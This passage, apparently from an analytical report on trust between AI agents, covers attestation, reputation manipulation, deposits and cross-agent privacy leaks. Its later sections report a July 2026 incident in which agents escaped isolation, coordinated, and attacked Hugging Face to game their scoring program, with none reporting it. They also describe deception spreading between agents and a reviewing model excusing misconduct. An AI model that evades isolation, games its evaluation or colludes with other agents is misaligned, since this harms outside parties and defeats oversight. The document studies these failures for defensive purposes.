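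The usual remedy is to give other parties evidence of what the log contained. In Kroehl's MolTrust system, both agents sign a record of their interaction. The system combines the hashes of many records into a single hash and publishes it on a public blockchain. If the travel company deleted a record, the airline could produce its own copy and show that it matches the published hash. The company that runs MolTrust still controls the registry. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes that each entry also include a hash of the policy the agent had committed to, so that an auditor can tell which rules applied. The paper presents TrustTrack as a blueprint and reports no test results.

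A plain hash also fails to hide an input that has only a few possible values. If the logged input is "can manage steps: no", anyone can hash both possible answers and see which one matches. Including a secret key or random number in the calculation prevents this.

Like a signed message, an unaltered log entry can still be false. A program could record "calendar check passed" without opening the calendar. If the check and the logging code both run in a TEE, the attestation covers the code that writes the entries, which makes a false entry much harder to produce. Otherwise, the log is mainly useful after a dispute arises, when the airline can compare it with its own records.

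### Ethical Hyper-Velocity

Sharma's EHV would combine a runtime check, attestation and signed records. A program in a TEE would turn the rules into a grammar that defines every action the agent may write. Before the model chooses each token, the program sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. In Sharma's example, a regulator cuts the maximum dose of a cancer drug from 1.5 to 0.75 mg/m², and the agent can no longer write a higher dose.

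Sharma estimates that a remote attestation takes at least 200 milliseconds, which is too slow to do for every action. EHV therefore attests the current rules once every 60 seconds. A new rule could take up to 59 seconds to take effect. In that time, agents taking 500,000 actions an hour would take about 8,194 under the old rule. Sharma compares this with the 168 million actions they would take during a 14-day manual review. Both figures include actions that the new rule would have allowed, so they greatly overstate the harm.

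Sharma tested a formal model of the design with a program that explores every state the model can reach. The program found no violation in 324 states, which is useful evidence that the enforcement logic is consistent, but the model had only one agent and three possible actions. Sharma reports no speed measurements, and the claimed delay of under a millisecond is a target.

The grammar also controls only the form of an action. Sharma acknowledges that a permitted action with a harmful purpose would go ahead and receive a signed record of compliance. In the rebooking, for example, the grammar couldn't verify whether an appointment mentioned in a free-text message was real.

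EHV stops all agents when it can't renew an attestation. This prevents them from acting under outdated rules, but it also lets anyone who can block the connection shut them down.

### Actions outside the measured program

An attestation document covers a program but not the information the program takes from elsewhere. The airline could remove the free seats on the 9.40 flight from its seat inventory, then run an honest, public check against that data. The check would pass and the document would be valid. The travel company could also add a false appointment to the calendar before the check reads it.

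The language model may also run outside the protected hardware. Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, and in EHV's design the model runs on an unprotected graphics processor. The attested code can show which service it contacted, but the airline has to decide whether to trust that service.

Messages can also bypass the program. The airline can protect itself by rejecting any message without an attestation document, but the passenger can't tell from valid documents whether the company also emailed her medical file to someone else. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job, not only which code it runs. This is closer to what she needs to know, but it still depends on observing every channel.

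### Changes after verification

Evidence can also become outdated when someone changes the rules, the prompt or the model. The systems differ in which changes they would detect:

| What changes | Proof-of-Guardrail | ATI's released software | EHV's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | The measurement no longer matches | The report doesn't cover them | Agents adopt the new rules within about a minute |
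| The agent's prompt | Not detected | The hash no longer matches | Not covered |
| The model | Not detected if the provider updates it under the same name | The report no longer matches | Not covered |

ATI could also miss a model update that keeps the same name if its report identifies the model only by name. FlashProve would detect the update because its commitment covers the model's weights.

Producing evidence often reduces the risk. Proof-of-Guardrail can produce a new document for every reply, whereas ATI's simulation checked an agent only when a request first entered the group of organisations, so agents that the request reached later went unchecked.

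Even harmless edits, such as correcting a spelling mistake or adding the passenger's name or today's date, change the prompt's hash. The travel company would have to keep details like the name and date out of the part it hashes, but the unhashed part could then contain an instruction to mislead. Updating the guardrail changes its measurement, so every airline would need the new expected value before it could accept the agent's messages.

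The evidence can also lose its value even if the guardrail stays the same. If someone discovers a wording that gets past the guardrail, the TEE will continue to sign valid documents for the flawed version. Someone has to tell the airline, which then has to remove that version's measurement from its list of accepted values. Jin and colleagues leave the choice of good guardrails to a community process of research, shared benchmarks and attempts to break them.

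## Reputation, trust scores and financial stakes

Before choosing an airline, the passenger's agent could look at how each airline's agent has treated earlier passengers. This record is weaker evidence about a particular message than an attestation is, but it can include conduct that no check detects, such as failing to mention a later flight.

### A public record and a private threshold

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is a private threshold that a person or agent sets for each task they delegate. The passenger's agent might ask almost any airline's agent for a departure time, but require a long and clean record before telling one about her wheelchair.

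In the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, an agent's record would also determine how much freedom it gets. A little-trusted agent would have a cap on its transactions and a person overseeing it, while one with a high reputation would work mostly alone. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, its access tokens would stop working along the whole chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues have not built or tested this system.

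An agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. For example, an airline's agent could give thousands of correct departure times and then mislead the few passengers who need a difficult rebooking.

Ratings also reflect only what the raters notice, so an agent can improve its reputation by deceiving people successfully. For example, a passenger who never learns that the 9.40 flight had room may give the airline's agent a good rating for finding her a seat on Thursday.

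### From ratings to a score

The beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002, gives an agent with r good and s bad outcomes the score

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This treats every agent as if it had started with one good and one bad outcome. If all success rates are equally likely at the outset and the outcomes are independent, the score is the agent's expected success rate given its record. Four airline agents might score as follows:

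| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| 98 good, 2 bad | 99/102 = 0.97 |
| None | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 8 good, all invented | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 3/12 = 0.25 |

Even if the eight ratings were genuine, 0.90 would be a much less certain estimate than 0.97. The agent's true success rate would have a 95% chance of lying between 0.66 and almost 1.

Cairn, a rating service for agents and the tools they use, accounts for this uncertainty by pulling the score towards 0.5 when there is little evidence (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026, *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*). If the ratings have a total weight of n, the confidence is c = n / (n + 3), and the adjusted score is c times the beta score plus (1 − c) times 0.5. The eight invented ratings would then produce 0.79, while the agent with a hundred genuine ones would keep 0.96. One rating of zero would lower a new agent's score only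 to 0.46.

Cairn also halves the weight of each rating every three days. This makes sense for an online service that breaks and is soon working again, but it is too forgiving of dishonesty. An agent that lied to passengers could wait 30 days, and its bad ratings would then have only about a thousandth of their original weight.

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations with dishonest agents. Agents that gave every peer the lowest rating did little damage until they made up close to half of all raters. The system then flagged nearly every honest agent as bad.

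The simulations also showed that avoiding agents with low scores can make the scores less informative. When agents picked partners at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 accounts for both missed liars and false accusations, and 1 is perfect). When they refused to deal with any agent scoring below a fixed threshold, F1 fell to 0.07, because agents that nobody used received no further ratings. A cautious passenger's agent would use such a threshold, but if every agent did, there would be too few ratings to identify the liars.

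### Fake and discarded identities

Inventing raters, as the agent with eight false ratings did, is a Sybil attack. An agent can also abandon a bad record by registering under a new name. The agent with two good and eight bad outcomes can raise its score from 0.25 to 0.50 this way.

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this second problem in 2001, using a model in which strangers deal with each other repeatedly and can change names for free. They showed that newcomers, even honest ones, then have to accept worse treatment until they have proved themselves, and that no stable arrangement does substantially better. They considered two remedies, an entry fee and identifiers that each person can obtain only once.

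The beta formula can impose such a penalty by treating every agent as if it had started with one good and nine bad outcomes, which gives (r + 1) / (r + s + 10). A newcomer then scores 0.10, so few agents would gain by starting again. But an honest newcomer would need 80 good outcomes to reach 0.90, instead of eight under the original formula.

In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no useful scoring rule can prevent Sybil attacks (invented ratings from fake identities) if it considers only the pattern of ratings and treats all raters alike. An attacker can copy the entire network of agents and ratings using fake identities. The copy has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the fake identity in the top-scoring agent's position gets that agent's score.

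Scores calculated from one agent's point of view can resist this attack. The passenger's agent might start with the few raters her travel company already knows, and count others only if those raters vouch for them. Fake identities that vouch only for each other would then have no influence. This works less well for a new travel company, which knows few raters.

### The three registries of ERC-8004

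ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents and their reputations on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. It went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* describes its three registries:

- The identity registry assigns each agent a number, represented by a token that the owner can transfer. The token can link to a registration file that describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services.
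- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each record contains a number and two optional labels, such as "uptime", and can link to a file with proof of payment. An agent's owner and operators cannot rate it, but any other account can. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, though the record of it remains.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, with a verdict of 0 or 1. Validators might repeat the work with their own money at stake, or rely on secure hardware or zero-knowledge proofs.

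Feedback is attached to the agent's number, so someone who buys the token presumably gets the reputation too. An owner could then discard an identity with a bad record and buy one with a good record.

### How people use the registries

The study, published in June 2026, collected every identity and reputation event on three networks from launch until 13 May. It covers 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records. The researchers found no confirmed validation registry on any of the main networks, so the part of ERC-8004 designed for the highest stakes remains untested.

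| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
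| Rated agents left with no feedback once flagged reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations do not correspond to working agents. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file, and 446 transactions created almost half of the agents. Some of these registrations are legitimate, since owners may reserve an identity before they need it and platforms register agents for their customers, but the number of registrations is still a poor measure of use. Of the agents with a usable description, 67% advertised trading or other financial services, mostly with the same few descriptions.

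The feedback values often measure different things. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were labelled as revenue. Another 2,946 records on Base were labelled "trade", and all had a value of zero. On Ethereum, reviewers seem to have used the label "review" for both 5-point and 100-point scales. An average of such numbers has no clear meaning, even if every reviewer is honest.

Nearly all feedback also lacks evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. The researchers looked for payments that reviewers had not mentioned, but only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made any payment of the relevant type during the study. Some of the others may have reviewed free services, which would leave no payment record.

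### How cheaply a score can change

The reputation registry can return the plain average of an agent's ratings, and a reviewer may submit almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of (n + 1)t − nm changes the average to t. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

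Limiting ratings to a maximum of 100 stops this attack but not a slower one. To raise the average from m to t, an attacker needs

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. The researchers applied the formula to feedback that appeared to use a 100-point scale, and found that one extra rating would be enough for the median agent on each network. On Base, that costs about a quarter of a cent. Even the strict formula for newcomers, with its 80 good outcomes, would cost an attacker only about 22 cents in fees there.

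According to the study, the median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times this cost. This ratio shows how cheap an attack is but not how profitable, because an attacker would not gain everything the agent had earned. Cheap attacks become more dangerous if permissions depend on reputation. Under the proposal of Tomašev and colleagues, a competitor could submit false bad ratings to make an honest agent's access tokens stop working.

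To look for manipulation, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer, and flagged reviewers with the same original source. Sharing a source doesn't prove fraud, since a currency exchange might fund many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long series of agents, which looks automated. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged accounts, about 45 in total, wrote 96% of the feedback.

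For agents that also had feedback from other reviewers, the researchers compared average scores with and without the flagged feedback. The flagged feedback had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. The researchers did not test whether anyone lost money as a result.

The standard's designers meant users to choose which reviewers to count, rather than treat the plain average as a measure of trust. They also expected other services to assess the reviewers, but the study concludes that these services do not yet exist. It recommends fixed units for each label, a median instead of an average, evidence of a real interaction, and a limit on the combined influence of accounts with the same funder.

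The limit on shared funders seems the most important of these. A few extreme ratings barely move a median, but flagged accounts wrote 93% of the feedback on Base, so they would determine the median too. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, but an operator could pay its own agent through a fake customer and lose only the fees.

### Deposits and proof of misconduct

A deposit can make misconduct expensive even for an agent that plans to discard its identity. Tomašev and colleagues propose the following procedure:

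1. The agent's side pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and releases money according to fixed rules.
2. The task counts as successful unless the client objects within an agreed period and puts up an equal deposit.
3. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it.
4. The contract returns the agent's deposit or takes some or all of it, depending on the panel's ruling.

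If someone discovers a fault after the period has ended, the agent keeps its deposit but its reputation falls.

Suppose misconduct brings a gain of g, and the client can prove it with probability p. A deposit D deters an operator that cares only about money if pD > g. If an airline gains €40 by concealing a seat on the 9.40 flight, and passengers can prove half of these cases, any deposit above €80 is enough. If they can prove only one case in a hundred, the deposit must exceed €4,000. The passenger would then also have to put up more than €4,000 to object, which the airline can afford much more easily.

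The deposit therefore depends mainly on how easily a client can prove misconduct. A missed deadline is easy to prove, and so is a false statement that the 9.40 is full, if the passenger has the signed message and the panel can see the seat inventory. But Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning was correct or its action safe. It can record and enforce a verdict once someone else has reached one.

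Ethical misconduct is often harder to prove than a false statement. Whether the airline's agent misled the passenger by leaving out the 9.40 flight depends on whose definition of misleading applies. A single refusal rarely proves unequal treatment, so it would not justify taking the deposit. Panel members may also disagree even if they have a written policy, as Im's two annotators did.

Tomašev and colleagues also mention games in which several agents judge a result and those who agree with the majority share a reward. This encourages each judge to predict what the others will say. The truth is usually the easiest answer to predict when the question is factual, but on an ethical question the judges might settle on whatever is customary in the industry.

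Their framework keeps dividing a task until someone can verify each part, and the same approach could make the deposit fairer. The airline could promise to list every flight before noon that has a free seat and can carry the wheelchair, and forfeit its deposit if it left one out. A panel could use records to decide whether it had. Choosing the promise would then require the ethical judgement, and the contract would cover only conduct that the parties had anticipated.

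### Governance-as-a-Service

An operator can also calculate a score from its own runtime checks, which examine every action, not just those that lead to a complaint. In *Governance-as-a-Service*, Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary (2025) propose a rule monitor that does this. They call the score the Trust Factor and distinguish it from reputation, which also includes outside audits and users' opinions.

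Their system has three kinds of rules. It normally blocks an action that breaks a coercive rule, such as a limit on the size of a trade, and gives a warning when an action breaks a normative rule. Mimetic rules describe good practice, such as presenting several points of view in an essay. If an agent has taken N actions, with c coercive, n normative and m mimetic violations, its Trust Factor is

TF = w₁(1 − c/N) + w₂(1 − n/N) + w₃(1 − m/N) − w₄S

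S is the sum of the violations' severities, with recent ones counting for more, and the operator chooses the weights w₁ to w₄. However, the paper's appendix gives a different formula:

TF = 1 − (w₁c + w₂n + w₃m + w₄S) / (N + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

The two formulas treat serious violations very differently. Suppose an agent has taken 100 actions and has just committed one violation of severity 1. With the paper's recommended severity weight for trading, 0.6, the severity term subtracts 0.6 from the score in the first formula but only 0.006 in the second. The published results don't show which formula is right. The appendix gives the range of scores as 0 to 1, but the essay-writing agents scored between 1.3 and 2.3.

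Gaurav and colleagues tested the system on simulated essay writing and share trading with three open-weight models. In the trading test, it blocked 33 of 42 trades for exceeding the position size limit, yet the average Trust Factor was 0.67, compared with 0.73 when nothing enforced the rules. When the researchers added deliberate violations, the system blocked 693 trades and the average was still 0.64, so the score barely reflected how often the agents broke the rules.

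In a comparison with other filters, 95% of the actions that the system blocked were harmful, and it caught 90% of all harmful actions. The figures for OpenAI's moderation service were 89% and 85%. The designers took these measurements in their own simulations. Attackers initially got past the system in 35% to 50% of attempts, depending on the method. After the designers revised the rules, this fell to 10% to 20%, but they measured the improvement with the same attacks that had prompted the revisions.

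Mistakes in the rules carry over into any score calculated from them. For example, one sample rule against hate speech searches for "racist", "hate" or "discriminate". If the passenger's agent wrote that an airline must not discriminate against wheelchair users, it would break this rule and lose trust.

In the appendix, a highly trusted agent also gets only a warning for breaking a coercive rule, although the main text says that the system always blocks such actions. Always blocking them is clearly better for medical information, since an agent's good record doesn't make the passenger's diagnosis any less private.

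### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a free open-source package released in April 2026, bases an agent's permissions on its score. A Microsoft blog post by mosiddi (2026), *Agent Governance Toolkit*, explains how it works. A policy engine compares each tool call with the organisation's rules, and a classifier looks for dangerous aims however the agent words them. Each agent has a decentralised identifier with signing keys, a list of capabilities and a named human sponsor. It also has a trust score from 0 to 1000, which by default gives it these permissions:

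| Score | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Below 400 | Read information, in an isolated environment |
| 400 to 699 | Use ordinary tools for its assigned work |
| 700 to 899 | Coordinate other agents and use more powerful tools |
| 900 or more | Full access, including changing the rules |

New agents start at the lowest level. A score falls if an agent goes too long without a sign of good conduct, so an agent that handles rare accessibility requests could lose permissions just because few people need it. The highest level is riskier, because an agent that has followed the rules well enough may be able to change them. Operators can alter all these settings, and a cautious operator would let only people change the rules.

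Violations can lower an agent's trust score while it works. *Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) describes a system in which an agent can declare its planned actions and have them approved before it starts. If it then attempts something else, the operator can choose to block the action, only record it, or let it proceed while lowering the score and raising an alert. The last option might be acceptable for an unplanned search of flight times, but if the agent sent a message containing the passenger's diagnosis, the penalty would come after the harm was done.

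Siddique, who created the toolkit, says a policy check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* also reports this figure and more than 9,500 software tests. The speed is Microsoft's own measurement, and software tests show only that the code does what its programmers intended. Neither Microsoft post reports how often the classifier is wrong, how many points a violation costs, or whether agents with high scores behave better later. Siddique also says the toolkit does not guarantee compliance with any regulation.

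The passenger's agent could use the toolkit to require a score of at least 700 from the airline's agent. But each organisation sets its own rules and thresholds, so two airlines' agents could both score 700 even if one airline's rules are laxer than the other's.

### One score for different tasks and cultures

A single score can hide serious misconduct towards a small group. Suppose the airline's agent handles 2,000 requests in a month, 12 of them from wheelchair users, and misleads all 12 but treats everyone else well. Even if every violation is detected, its beta score is 1,989/2,002, or 0.99. It would also stay within the example limit in mosiddi's post, which restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy.

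There is little evidence that scores carry over from one setting to another. A study of ERC-8004 found no significant correlation between the scores the same agents received on different blockchains. This could reflect differences in the agents' work, the rating scales or the amount of fake feedback.

Popularity is also a poor substitute. Chard and colleagues had an AI model rate comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with the votes the agents had received. A second AI model broadly agreed with the first, but both judged only comments, not how the agents treated the people they worked for.

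Scores may carry over even less well between cultures, because people disagree about what counts as good conduct. Some customers might see a blunt refusal as honest, while others would find it rude and prefer a polite evasion. An average of their ratings would reflect neither view. The airline's narrow definition of "misleading" causes a similar problem, because its agent could have a perfect record without ever mentioning the 9.40.

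Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials, each covering one skill or type of task. Cairn similarly allows separate ratings for seven qualities, including accuracy, reliability and safety, but none specifically for honesty or equal treatment. The passenger's agent could then look for ratings of accessible rebookings from raters who share her definition of misleading.

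Narrower records also contain less evidence. If the airline's agent had treated 11 of the 12 wheelchair users well, it would score 0.86 for those requests, but the 95% interval would run from 0.64 to 0.98. A travel company could get better evidence by combining the records of all its clients who use wheelchairs. If it has the data, it could also check later whether the flights that the airline's agent failed to mention had left with suitable empty seats. That would reveal omissions that passengers never noticed and so could not reflect in their ratings.

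## Violations that arise between agents that each pass their checks

The passenger's rebooking may involve more than two agents, and her diagnosis can reach someone who should not have it even if every agent passes its checks. Suppose the airline hires a contractor to lift wheelchair users aboard, and her insurer pays for assistance and flight changes. The agents send these messages:

| From | To | Message | Why the sender's rules permit it |
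|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's agent | Airline's agent | Chair size, battery type, cannot manage steps | The airline needs all three |
| Airline's agent | Contractor's agent | Gate, time, cannot manage steps | The contractor has to lift her aboard |
| Contractor's agent | Insurer's agent | Bill for lifting her and for keeping a bag of medicine cold | The insurer pays for both |
| Airline's agent | Insurer's agent | Fare difference and her earlier flights under the policy | The insurer has to confirm that the policy covers her |

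Her earlier flights show that she visits the same city every six months and climbed the aircraft steps herself last time. The insurer now has three clues: the refrigerated medicine, the regular trips and the change in her mobility. Neither message contains the last clue, which the insurer can get only by comparing the two.

Suppose 1% of the insurer's customers who use wheelchairs have a certain neurological illness, and each clue is five times as common among people who have it. If the clues are otherwise independent, either the contractor's bill or the airline's message alone raises the probability that she has the illness from 1% to about 5%. All three clues together raise it to 56%.

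### Why local compliance does not add up

A monitor with access to every message could enforce a rule such as "do not let the insurer hold both the bill and the flight history". This is a safety property in Schneider's sense, since the violation happens at a definite moment, when the second of the two messages arrives. But the contractor's monitor receives the same bill whether or not the airline has already written to the insurer, so it must make the same decision either way. Always allowing the bill would sometimes complete the violation, and always blocking it would leave the contractor unpaid.

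To catch the problem, a check would need to see the other messages to the insurer, know what the insurer already holds, and work out what someone could infer from all of it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes this kind of disclosure as the one that controls on single steps address least.

Stricter limits on each agent do not solve the problem. A designer might require that

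I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

where the left side is the average amount of information that agent i's output Oᵢ reveals about its sensitive data Sᵢ, and εᵢ is the agent's limit. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows that every agent in a sequence can stay within its limit while the sequence as a whole reveals much more. Suppose one agent reports that claim 4471 included refrigerated medicine, and another reports that claim 4471 belongs to the passenger. Neither report by itself reveals anything about her health, but together they do.

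Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, used 119 invented scenarios to test whether an attacker could infer sensitive information by combining answers from separate agents. In one scenario, separate agents held customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. By questioning each agent, an attacker could learn that John had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but had no diagnosed heart condition. The attacker could then infer that he was worried about his heart. The attacker started with a correct plan of what to ask, so the tests measure what a well-prepared attacker could learn. When each agent reasoned only from its own data, the attacker usually learned at least some of the sensitive information, except from agents built on GPT-5.

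### Long chains and shared models

Chains of agents also fail through ordinary mistakes. If each of n steps complies with probability p and failures are independent, the whole chain complies with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, a 20-step chain complies with probability about 0.82, and a 69-step chain with probability about 0.5. For a 20-step chain to comply 99% of the time, each step must comply with probability about 0.9995.

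Agents built on the same model may not fail independently, because they may misjudge the same requests. At the extreme, either all 20 steps fail or none do. In 1,000 rebookings, the two cases would compare as follows:

| | Independent failures | All steps fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected faulty steps | 200 | 200 |
| Rebookings with a fault | 182 | 10 |
| Faults in each of those | Usually one | 20 |

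Fewer passengers suffer a fault when failures coincide. Independent failures are close to the worst case, since no pattern of dependence can bring the chain's compliance below 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80. But when every agent in a passenger's chain fails, the passenger has no honest agent left to turn to.

Shared models are more harmful when agents check each other. Suppose each agent also inspects the message it receives and catches 90% of faults. An uncaught fault then occurs at 0.1% of steps, and the chain complies with probability 0.999²⁰, or 0.98. If the receiving agent misses the same kinds of faults that the sender makes, it catches none of them, and the probability falls back to 0.82, even if faults at different steps are still independent.

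*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in chains of approvals. An approving agent may treat the confidence reported by an earlier agent as independent evidence, or two compromised agents may vouch for each other while the user sees a claim of independent audit. The paper presents these as possible attacks and does not measure how often they work.

Rules shared by all agents can leave the same gap at every step. If all four agents in the rebooking follow the rule "send only what the recipient needs", each step may be certain to comply, and the insurer can still infer the illness. The formula pⁿ accounts only for violations within a single step, so it would give this chain a perfect score.

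### How readily agents believe each other

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that arranged meetings for a professor and several students. Each agent could access only its own user's calendar. In one configuration, all the agents ran on GPT-5.4, and in the other, one agent, usually the professor's, ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

The models refused direct requests to lie, but when a dishonest user presented false information to an agent as fact, the agent passed it on. In these tests, the user falsely claimed that another meeting had been cancelled, and the receiving agents changed existing commitments because of it. Some did so even after noting that nobody had verified the cancellation. The deception worked less often in the configuration with Claude, but the researchers had refined their attacks against GPT-5.4, so this is not a fair comparison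 of the models.

If the passenger herself entered an invented hospital appointment in her calendar, her agent could therefore repeat it in good faith. The agent would pass a check for deliberate lying, and the airline's agent might accept the appointment as real.

An agent can also cause harm without saying anything that a check would reject. In another test by Chugh and colleagues, one agent promptly answered every proposed meeting time with an excuse. The group often postponed the meeting beyond the requested week, because nobody had specified how many people had to attend. An airline's agent could keep asking reasonable questions until the cheap seats were gone.

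An agent can be more likely to carry out a harmful request when it comes from another agent than when it comes from elsewhere. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with a harmful request. Seventeen carried it out when it was in the prompt, 15 when it was in a document the agent retrieved, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The agents also belonged to one system, where some trust between them is normal, so the results may not apply to a stranger's agent.

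In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, including one that led to the disclosure of 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious. This is a poor safeguard against combined disclosures, because the contractor's bill and the list of flights both look innocent on their own.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI formed a large group that no one had authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. Its three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

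OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They were trying to learn from Hugging Face's data how that program worked.

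Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also took orders from others they knew only by a name on the board. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

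However, obedience was probably not the main cause. An AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment. METR did not check these classifications in detail. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could have agreed because most shared a model, because their tasks were similar or because they were trained to cooperate, and the investigation couldn't separate these causes.

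The agents also had the identity problem, because anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But no trusted issuer had confirmed who held each key, so signatures could show only that two messages came from the same key-holder, not that the key-holder had the right to give orders. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

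Agents occasionally restrained each other. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first agent seems to have dropped the idea.

The incident shows that an operator can't assume its agents act separately just because it started them separately. But these agents all worked for one operator, on hacking tests with some safety filters turned off. Agents of competing travel companies would have less in common, so we can't infer from this incident how likely they are to conspire.

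### Reporting and excusing other agents

METR also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the misconduct. It found between three and six, and none reported it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board, even though its members were committing the misconduct.

An operator could at least give agents a way to report. Whether these agents would have used one is unknown, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model and METR couldn't run experiments on it.

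The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second review suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

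This is evidence of leniency, but not necessarily of loyalty between models. Im's judge model also approved most forbidden changes, which were ordinary customer-service errors. METR did not notice the reviewing model lying but could not rule it out. To test for loyalty, a researcher could give the same transcripts to several models, attribute the misconduct to a person in half of them, and compare the verdicts.

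### Tracking information across organisations

FORGE, by Palumbo and colleagues, can follow information through several agents, but it requires every agent's events to pass through one trusted monitor. In the rebooking, four organisations would have to attach labels to the passenger's data and respect each other's labels.

A label such as "for boarding assistance only" would help with some misuse. For example, the insurer would know not to use the contractor's bill to set her premium. *Agents That Know Too Much* counts sending accurate data for the wrong purpose as a privacy violation, even if nothing secret leaks. But labels work less well against inference, because a list of flights has no medical content to label, and someone would have to foresee which combinations of data are sensitive.

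Removing one of the messages may be easier. The contractor could bill the airline, which would send the insurer a single total for assistance. The insurer would not learn about the refrigerated medicine and could not compare the lift with her earlier boarding, but it would have less detail for detecting an inflated bill.

### Limits on who may talk to whom

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) proposes filtering each message according to its recipient, and argues that earlier defences did not base their main decision on who would receive the data. It cites one study in which models identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions. This is a reason to put the filter outside the model. Such a filter could let the airline's agent tell the contractor about steps but send the insurer only a price.

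*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests larger partitions, which would separate markets for agents from each other and from the human economy. It cites as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Partitions could slow the spread of such a failure, but they wouldn't protect the passenger, because all four organisations have legitimate reasons to communicate.

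Separation can also stop agents from doing their work. In the scheduling experiments, the professor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes had to find a time that suited seven teaching assistants. When it kept a separate memory for each conversation, it failed in all ten runs because it couldn't combine the assistants' answers. With one shared memory, it succeeded in nine. But in a related test, the shared memory led it to send students updates about meetings that didn't involve them.

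When agents have no reason to communicate, banning all messages between them makes monitoring much easier, because any message is a violation whatever it contains. During the July incident, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours. A simple count of traffic on the service they used could have raised an alarm more than two days before the main attack, but only if the operator had known that the service could carry messages.

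### Monitors for whole groups

A group monitor checks the combined disclosures of several agents. Patil and colleagues tested a version in which the agents shared their histories of questions and answers and voted on each new request, and any one agent could block it. They compared this with defences in which each agent decided separately. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful scenarios in which the attacker learned nothing, and the second is the share of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

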